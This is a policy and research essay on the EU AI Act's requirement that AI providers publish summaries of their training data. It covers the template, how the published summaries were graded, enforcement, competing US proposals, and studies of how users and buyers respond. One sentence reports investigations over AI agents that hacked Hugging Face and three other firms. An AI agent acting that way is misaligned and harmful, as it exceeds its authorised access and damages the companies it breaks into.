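Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Providers of free and open models must too. According to Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, "including copyright holders", exercise and enforce their rights. To protect trade secrets, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed" under the same recital.

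Providers have to use a standard form, which the European Commission published in July 2025 with its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The notice is also meant to help people whose personal data is in a training set, companies that build on the models, and researchers. It briefly says consumer rights "may also be relevant", and suggests that knowing how companies use their data might help users avoid being locked in to one provider.

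The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why they can't recover the information. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $2,500 per violation in California.

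EU lawmakers later postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*, their May 2026 agreement did not delay the training data duty.

### What the form requires

The form opens with general facts about the data, including the latest collection date, the languages and the approximate size. For text, a provider gives the size as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The main part covers the sources, and the level of detail varies by type of source.

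| Source | What the provider must publish | What it can keep confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link if there is one; a general description of the others | The names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has licences, and for which media | Who granted them and on what terms |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public; a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
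| Websites it scraped | Its crawlers (the programs that collect pages) and how they behave, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The other 90% of domain names, and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or data from its other services, and a description of those services | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | Which models on the market generated it, and information about any other models that did | How much it used |

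In the last part of the summary, providers must describe how they respect copyright opt-outs and how they removed illegal content. EU copyright law lets companies copy online material for data analysis unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets the provider used for that medium. This rule can hide important sources. If OpenAI had to fill in the form for GPT-3 and counted only Common Crawl and Wikipedia as public datasets, Wikipedia's share would be 3 ÷ 413, or 0.7%. OpenAI could leave Wikipedia unnamed, even though GPT-3 went through it more than three times in training. The form does not require providers to report how heavily they weighted each dataset, so this repeated use could also go undisclosed.

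The domain list has a bigger gap because it covers only sites that the provider scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a provider that got a newspaper's articles from there has to name Common Crawl but not the newspaper. The list may also omit small sites that the provider scraped itself. A company that scraped two million domains would have to list only 200,000 of them, and smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

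The European Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular unlisted domain. This would be a limited form of the membership access that Shen and colleagues describe, but it is voluntary and covers websites, not individual works.

The Commission requires developers to disclose little about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the licensing agreements. That reasoning makes sense for a publisher that signed an agreement, but less so for a journalist whose articles reached the developer through a publisher or content aggregator, because the journalist may never have seen the contract.

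The campaign group Open Future had proposed a stricter form. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the group complains that the AI Office adopted its proposed categories of data source but replaced exact dataset sizes and proportions with broad ranges.

### Five summaries by January 2026

At first the large developers changed little about what they disclosed. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that each company published only a very brief description of the training data in its model card, as it had for earlier models.

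In January 2026, researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla searched for the summaries using search engines and AI search tools, then checked model repositories, legal pages and technical reports by hand (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries from any of them.

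They then searched an index of open models and found four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They also found a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the official form and assessed it as a fifth summary, although Microsoft had titled it "Data Summary" and had not presented it as the summary the Act requires.

To do so, they turned the form into 242 checks, such as one for the provider's name and another for its contact details. Each check scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and important ones count for more. Checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, and checks on accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score.

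| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft left whole sections out of its document. In response to the form's question about whether the provider used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question.

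The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall scores as averages of the section scores, but the printed figures don't match. SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness average 70%, but its printed overall score is 86%. Bielik's average 83%, but its printed score is 71%. Using the recalculated averages would put Bielik ahead of SmolLM3, though Phi-4 comes last either way.

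A high score mainly shows that a provider filled in the form well. The form requires very little detail about licensed data, so Bria AI, which trained only on licensed data, could score well without naming any licensors. The usefulness scores are the researchers' own judgements. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, but they did not ask any authors or publishers to try the summaries. In *Recommendations*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) suggest that the AI Office test the form with the people it is meant for and host all the summaries on one website.

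### What the large developers have published since

Most large developers published their first summaries shortly before the AI Office could start issuing fines. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July 2026, about seven months after Gemini 3 came out. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, three months after the model's release and four days before enforcement began. Both were late, because the Commission's notice requires a summary by the time a model reaches the EU market. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has the same date as the model's release.

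The Dublin researchers had found 39 summaries by 7 August, and their running list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80. Some of the increase comes from new models and a longer search. But all six companies that had published nothing in January now have at least one summary on the list, so the prospect of fines probably contributed too.

The list also includes 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the researchers couldn't find one. Four are IBM models, although IBM got full marks for training data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The count is preliminary, and some of these summaries may exist but be hard to find.

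Of the 64 summaries graded so far, ten received at least a B+ for both transparency and usefulness. None of the ten comes from a leading US or Chinese developer. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness.

OpenAI names Common Crawl as a source of GPT-5.5's training data but doesn't identify which of its dated collections it used, so a newspaper checking for its own articles can't tell which collection to search. OpenAI also collected pages with its own crawler, GPTBot, between about 2018 and December 2025. Where the EU form requires a list of domain names, OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals".

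The articles might also have come through a company that resells news archives. The form has "yes" and "no" boxes for whether the provider has licensing agreements, but OpenAI added and ticked a box marked "Other", explaining that its partnerships "may include" access to non-public material. The newspaper would learn little from the summary.

Google's summary for Gemma 4 also describes types of website when it should name the sites. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled. This is probably the most damaging omission for rights holders, because the domain list is the only part of the form likely to name them.

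The crawler's name helps website owners somewhat, because they can use it to block GPTBot. But OpenAI already publishes that name elsewhere, and blocking the crawler does not remove articles from a model already trained on them. AI Accountability Lab found that some companies, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers.

Users could easily misread the section on their own data. OpenAI answers "no" to whether it trained GPT-5.5 on people's interactions with the model, presumably because there were none before the model existed. It then answers "yes" for its other services, which it says include ChatGPT. Someone who read only the first answer might wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on conversations.

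The summaries are better at showing differences between kinds of developer. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares 11 of them. Meta, OpenAI and xAI reported using all six source categories, counting OpenAI's "Other" as a yes. The Swiss AI Initiative used only public datasets for Apertus, and Bria AI used only licensed images. A designer who wants an image generator trained on licensed pictures could use this information, although the EU did not write the law mainly for that purpose.

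The size ranges are much less informative. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5 are all in the top range for text, but so is SmolLM3, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

### Who has acted on a summary

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some of them had not published a training data summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that fails to answer can get a second request and then a fine.

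Training data may not be the office's highest priority. In early December, it was preparing possible investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The European Commission says its AI Office will not check whether a provider trained on particular works. It may therefore take a whistleblower to expose a false summary, and the office has opened a channel for such reports.

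Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that any person or company can now complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach. This gives rights holders a simpler option when a summary leaves out a required answer. For example, a publisher could complain that a provider described types of website instead of listing domains. Anyone can see this from the summary, and the publisher would not have to prove that the provider copied its articles.

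Journalists and researchers have also used the summaries, mostly to show that they are missing or vague. When Euractiv asked about the missing summaries in January, Google and OpenAI said they were working to understand the requirements. Blankvoort and colleagues offered to discuss their findings with the four providers that had published official summaries. Only the Apertus team had responded when the paper was written, and it promised to take the criticisms into account in its next summary. That summary again got an A+ for usefulness, but its transparency grade fell from A to B+.

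None of these sources describes a rights holder who sued, negotiated a licence or opted out after learning from a summary that a developer had used their work. Rights holders have sued on other evidence. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025, before Anthropic had published any summary, for allegedly scraping its users' comments. AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in the summary Anthropic later published.

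The vague answers in the summaries are enough to explain the lack of examples. The US loan records were specific enough for community groups to use, whereas most AI summaries don't identify a single website and so give an individual publisher little to act on. Most of the large developers' summaries are also only a few months old, and a publisher might have used one in private licensing talks without telling anyone.

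### Proposals to give copyright holders more

Maynard reports that 38 organisations of creators and rights holders consider the current information about training data insufficient, and that the European Parliament has called for stronger transparency and payment for creators. In May 2026 the Commission began asking whether rights holders have adequate access to this information, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). The Commission may propose a change to the law in early 2027.

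In the United States, the TRAIN Act would let copyright holders ask whether developers trained on their works. Senators from both parties introduced it in July 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026. A copyright holder who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could ask a court clerk for a subpoena, which would require the developer to hand over copies of the works or records that identify them with certainty. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

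The EU and California laws leave developers with an incentive to say little. This presumption would weaken that incentive, because refusing to answer would make a lawsuit against them easier to win. The bill would still depend on people suspecting that a developer had used their work, and many photographers and small publishers would have no reason to suspect one company over another. A public list of scraped domains could give them a reason, so the two kinds of disclosure would work better together.

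Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis proposed a more public approach in February 2026. Under their CLEAR Act, developers would have to notify the US Copyright Office about the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model, and the office would keep a public database of the notices. Copyright holders could search it for their works without first accusing anyone, and journalists could use it too. But nearly every web page contains copyrighted text, so a complete notice for a large model could list billions of items. If the Copyright Office accepted broad descriptions instead, authors might learn no more from the notices than from the EU summaries. Both American bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

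In Britain, the House of Lords voted several times in 2025 to make developers disclose which copyrighted works they used, but the House of Commons rejected the idea each time. The resulting law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, instead required the government to report within nine months on copyright and AI, including transparency.

The TRAIN Act would help individual authors the most and people choosing a chatbot the least, because the developer would send its records to the copyright holder who requested them. The public might learn about those records only if the dispute reached court.

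## Buying, switching and sharing data after learning about training data

Training data disclosures could change what customers buy, which services they leave and what they let companies do with their data. Researchers have mostly asked people what they would do, which measures stated choice. Evidence on revealed choice comes from people's privacy settings and from a few occasions when customers objected to a company's plans for their work or conversations.

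### Intention to buy

Dharmaputri, Nyilasy and colleagues (2026), marketing researchers at the University of Melbourne, suspected that people resist AI products partly because the products seem cold and mechanical. In *The effects of human training data (HTD) explanation on purchase intention*, they tested whether people would be keener to buy a product after learning that its AI had learned from humans.

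In the first experiment, participants imagined crossing a road as a self-driving car came straight at them. Half read that the car's AI had learned from how millions of real drivers would react, and the others read nothing about its training. All then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to buy such a car. The researchers repeated the experiment with more people, then tried it with ready meals designed by an AI that had learned from millions of people's tastes.

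| Product | Participants | Intention with description | Intention without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 195 | 3.72 | 3.21 | 0.51 |
| Self-driving car, repeated | 298 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 0.05 |
| Ready meals | 273 | 4.67 | 4.54 | 0.13 |

Dharmaputri and colleagues report that only the first difference is statistically significant (p = 0.029). That p-value appears to come from a one-tailed test, which tests only for an increase. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.057, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold, although the result was stronger after the researchers adjusted for gender and attitudes to AI. The average of the three differences, weighted by sample size, is a rise of about 0.2 points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

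The description also made no difference to how likely people thought the car was to stop in time (69 out of 100 with the description, 68 without). If it made anyone keener to buy, it apparently didn't do so by persuading them that the car was safer. The researchers think the description made the AI seem more human, and they found some support for this in the second and third experiments.

The fourth experiment suggests that such a description might even put some people off. In it, 376 people said whether they would use companion robots for their ageing parents. Some read that the robots had learned from real care workers, and others that they had learned from best practice in aged care. Among people with very high trust in AI, those who read about care workers seemed less willing to use the robots. The evidence for this is weak, and the difference may simply arise because best practice sounds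 better than what care workers ordinarily do.

Each of the four experiments tested a single flattering or neutral sentence about the data. No participants compared rival products or spent any money, so the results are little evidence of how buyers would react to a full disclosure that included unwelcome facts.

### Sharing personal data

People also choose how much to tell an AI system about themselves. The results of two experiments on this choice seem to conflict.

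Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, introduced 240 people to SleepOptima, a fictitious sleep-advice app. Participants read that their data would go to a human expert, an AI system whose reasoning people could follow, or an AI system whose reasoning people could not follow. They then rated how willing they were to share 14 pieces of information, ranging from demographics to sexual activity.

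Participants noticed that one AI system was more transparent than the other, rating the transparent system 5.19 out of 7 for transparency and the opaque one 3.92. But their willingness to share data did not differ significantly, averaging 5.82 for the transparent system and 6.02 for the opaque one.

*Building Trust in AI Systems* (Mihale-Wilson, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 151 people and a personal AI system. Participants were more willing to share data, even fairly sensitive data, when they were told how the system collected and processed it. A long privacy policy and a shorter, more accessible version had about the same effect.

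One likely reason for the different results is that the two experiments explained different things. Rosenberger and colleagues described how the app arrived at its advice, which doesn't help someone who worries that the company will sell their sleep records. Mihale-Wilson and colleagues told people what would happen to their data, which was much more relevant to their decision.

The comparison groups may matter too. Everyone in the SleepOptima experiment, including those with the opaque system, read an explanation of similar length, so the experiment could not have detected whether simply receiving an explanation reassures people. The field experiment could, and its finding that length made no difference suggests that receiving an explanation may have been reassuring in itself. Some of the Manitoba volunteers likewise trusted a system more because it came with a description.

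Willingness to share data with SleepOptima was also near the top of the scale in every group, which left little room for transparency to raise it. The app was hypothetical, and people may be more willing to share data with a hypothetical app than with a real one. With samples this small, chance could explain some of the disagreement.

In both experiments, participants were not told what data had trained the system. But the field experiment suggests that companies could collect more data by publishing information about how they handle it. Whether that is good for users depends on how the companies actually handle the data.

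### What people would pay

In a conjoint study, also called a discrete-choice experiment, participants pick one of several versions of a product that differ in price and other features, so they have to give up one thing to get another. Researchers work out from many such choices how much participants value each feature.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants for the company Profound. Each made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions differed in price, in whether people reviewed the conversations, in whether the company trained its model on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. The value of a feature is then

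value in dollars = effect of the feature on choice ÷ effect of one dollar on choice

A promise not to train on conversations made people about 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a subscription, and each extra dollar a month made them about 1 point less likely to do so. The promise was therefore worth about $3 a month to them.

| Feature | Value per month | Choices in which it was the main reason |
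|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | – | 38% |

Users placed some value on keeping their conversations out of training, but nearly four times as much on keeping other people from reading them. The twelve topics for California's summaries don't include human review of conversations, so the summaries can leave out the practice these users would pay most to avoid.

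People valued keeping their conversations out of training at $2.42 for tasks they did not consider sensitive and $4.35 for highly sensitive ones. The users most concerned about their data valued it at close to $7. A company could perhaps attract these users by promising not to train on their conversations, but few others would pay much for that promise.

Zou's subscriptions did not differ in how well the assistant worked, so the study can't show whether people would accept a worse assistant in return for better data practices, which is often the choice they face. On Hugging Face, many developers evidently preferred strong models with undisclosed data. Zou also left out cases where people chose neither subscription, so the dollar values describe only people who would take one of the two.

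Other surveys suggest that people object more to data sharing in general than to AI training in particular. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, showed 300 American ChatGPT users short scenarios in which someone obtained their conversations. Participants found this more acceptable if they had given informed consent, or if the conversations were anonymous or had personal details removed. The recipient's purpose, which ranged from training AI models to advertising and fighting terrorism, made no detectable difference.

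On average, the same people said they would not give a chatbot access to their emails, search history or device in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their finances. This shows that people can consider chatbot conversations sensitive and still have them. The two can be consistent, because people got something useful from those conversations and could choose what to reveal.

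The studies so far concern people's own data. Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, looked at whether buyers care about other people's. They asked 168 people to choose between AI-generated pictures for their walls, at prices from $14.99 to $49.99. The pictures also differed in what the artist received if the AI had used their style:

- nothing
- a percentage of each sale
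- a flat fee for letting the AI learn the style
- nothing, because the AI used no artist's style

Buyers valued pictures more when the artist received a percentage, or when the AI had used no artist's style. Paying the artist a flat fee had no clear effect. Buyers may have thought it fairer for artists to earn more when their style sold more pictures. Because a flat fee is the option most like an ordinary training licence, advertising licensed training data may not help sell AI.

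In the same study, 87% of participants agreed that artists deserve fair compensation when an AI uses their style. Participants would also pay an average of $4.67 more for a picture in a named artist's style, so some of those who wanted artists compensated presumably also liked AI pictures that use an artist's style. Wang and colleagues call the choices between pictures revealed preferences, but they are better regarded as stated choices because nobody had to buy a picture.

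### Opting out of training

People might ignore most training data but still act when the data is their own. If so, many chatbot users would probably opt out of letting companies train on their conversations. Opting out is usually free where a service offers it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI and Microsoft described ways to opt out, while Google's and Meta's policies described no clear way to do so.

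Many users don't know that they have a decision to make. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in Britain who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. More than half (53.8%) did not know that companies could use their data to improve a model, and only 14.1% knew that they could opt out. The share who deliberately opt out is

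share who know they can × share of those who do

so it could not have been above about 14% in this group, even if everyone who knew about the option had used it. If half of them had, it would have been 7%.

The option has also been hard to use. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports that only five interview participants knew about ChatGPT's privacy controls. At that time, users who wanted to opt out and keep their chat history had to fill in a form linked from a help article. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) describes a later complaint that OpenAI had renamed the setting without updating its guides.

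*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures on use. It studied 354 Americans who had turned to chatbots for emotional support and so had unusually good reasons to care about privacy. Each participant considered four of nine privacy controls. Among those shown the training opt-out, 14% said they had used one in such conversations, while 46% of those shown a button for deleting conversations said they had used that.

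People were also less willing to confide in a chatbot, and felt less protected, with the opt-out than with the delete button. Some participants did not understand how training worked, and others doubted that the company would honour the setting. The setting made some worry for the first time that the chatbot might learn from their conversations and repeat them to strangers, which shows that a disclosure can alarm people even when it comes with a remedy. Kwesi and colleagues compared each control with the delete button, so these results don't show that offering an opt-out is worse than offering nothing.

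Knowing whether an assistant trains on conversations seems to matter more for whether users protect their data than being concerned about it. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their own assistant trained on them. Those who knew had adopted an average of 0.34 more protective measures, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats, than otherwise similar users. An extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more measures.

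Zou concludes that better disclosure would lead more people to protect themselves. That is plausible, but the survey can't establish it, because people who go into the settings to protect their privacy are also likely to learn the company's policy there. Even if Zou is right, the effect is modest, at a third of a protective measure per person.

A change at Anthropic in 2025 came close to being a full-scale test of how users respond to such disclosures. The company had previously trained on conversations only if users opted in. In August, it announced that it would start using them unless users switched the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). The Decoder's *Claude users must now opt out* reports that users on consumer plans had until 28 September to choose. Anthropic would keep data for up to five years if users agreed and for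 30 days if they refused.

Anthropic asked its users directly, so the share who refused would measure revealed choice much better than any survey. Both reports came out before the deadline, so neither could include that share. It would still need careful interpretation, since some people click through any notice that interrupts their work.

One company, the maker of the coding program Cursor, said in 2025 that half of its users had switched on a privacy mode (Willison, 2025). Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that this mode keeps their code out of training. But the mode is on by default for teams, so the half includes people who never made a choice. If 40 of every 100 users belonged to teams that kept the default, only 10 of the other 60 would have switched it on themselves. Programmers working on an employer's code also have more to lose than most chatbot users.

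People care more about training when the data is their own, but most of them don't act on that concern. Those who do act tend to know about the practice and have an easy way to stop it.

### Cara and Zoom

Artists reacted more strongly when they learned that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, planned to train AI on public posts. Many joined Cara, a portfolio site that bars AI-generated images. The site grew from about 40,000 to about 650,000 users in roughly a week around the start of June 2024.

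This is one of the clearest cases of people changing their behaviour because of training data, but the circumstances made a change unusually likely. The data was the artists' own work, they feared that the resulting AI would compete with them, and they had another site to move to. They also learned about Meta's plans from notices and from one another, so they did not have to find and read a technical summary.

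But joining Cara was free and artists could keep their Instagram accounts, so the number who joined isn't the number who left Instagram, where most of their audience and clients remained. To know whether the change lasted, we would need to know how many were still posting on Cara a year later and whether they posted less on Instagram. Even if all 610,000 newcomers had left Instagram for good, it would have lost about 0.03% of its roughly two billion users.

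The video-call company Zoom faced a similar reaction in August 2023, when people noticed that its terms of service seemed to let it train AI on customers' content. By 11 August, Zoom had revised the terms to say that it would not use customers' audio, video or chats to train AI models.

Very few of Zoom's customers can have read the terms themselves. A handful of readers objected, journalists and social media users spread their concerns, and Zoom gave way before most customers had to decide whether to leave. Those customers included businesses, doctors and schools with confidential calls to protect, and they could have moved to a rival fairly easily. The episode is better evidence that disclosure can help intermediaries put pressure on a company than that it leads individuals to switch.

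### Business buyers and licensed data

Businesses also have reason to care about training data because they could face a copyright claim over something an AI system produces for them. Several companies sell products with this risk in mind. Adobe trained its image generator Firefly on a restricted collection, mainly licensed stock pictures and works out of copyright, and markets it as safe for commercial use. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit founded in 2024, certifies AI models whose developers had permission to use the copyrighted works in their data.

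A certificate solves some of the problems with longer disclosures. Like a restaurant grade, it reduces a complicated subject to something a buyer can take in at a glance, and someone outside the company awards it. It doesn't show whether the model performs well.

Sales alone make it hard to tell whether customers chose these products because of their training data. Adobe has built Firefly into Photoshop, which many designers already use, so a design studio might choose Firefly for convenience. Adobe also offers to cover certain copyright claims against some business customers, which may attract buyers with no interest in the training data.

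Microsoft and Google offer similar legal protection without training only on licensed data, so it is possible to test whether businesses choose Firefly for its training data or for the protection. If they still preferred Firefly when a rival offered equally good protection at the same price, the training data would be affecting their choice directly. If they no longer had a preference, that would mean they only wanted someone else to bear the legal risk. Purchasing records or interviews with buyers could show which it is better than Adobe's own account of why its customers like Firefly.

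There is firmer evidence that companies expect business customers to care about their own data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company doesn't train on business customers' data by default, whereas consumers have to opt out. Anthropic's 2025 change likewise didn't apply to its plans for workplaces, schools and governments. The companies would be unlikely to give up this data if they thought organisations didn't mind. But this concerns confidentiality more than copyright, and a contract protects customers without their having to study a disclosure.

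When an organisation chooses an AI system based on training data disclosures, the people who use it may have no say. In Zou's survey, only 28% of Copilot's paid plans were personal purchases, and employers or schools provided the rest. By contrast, 79% of ChatGPT's paying users bought their own subscriptions. A disclosure that persuaded a few purchasing departments could therefore change which assistant many Copilot users have, while most ChatGPT subscribers would have to be persuaded individually.
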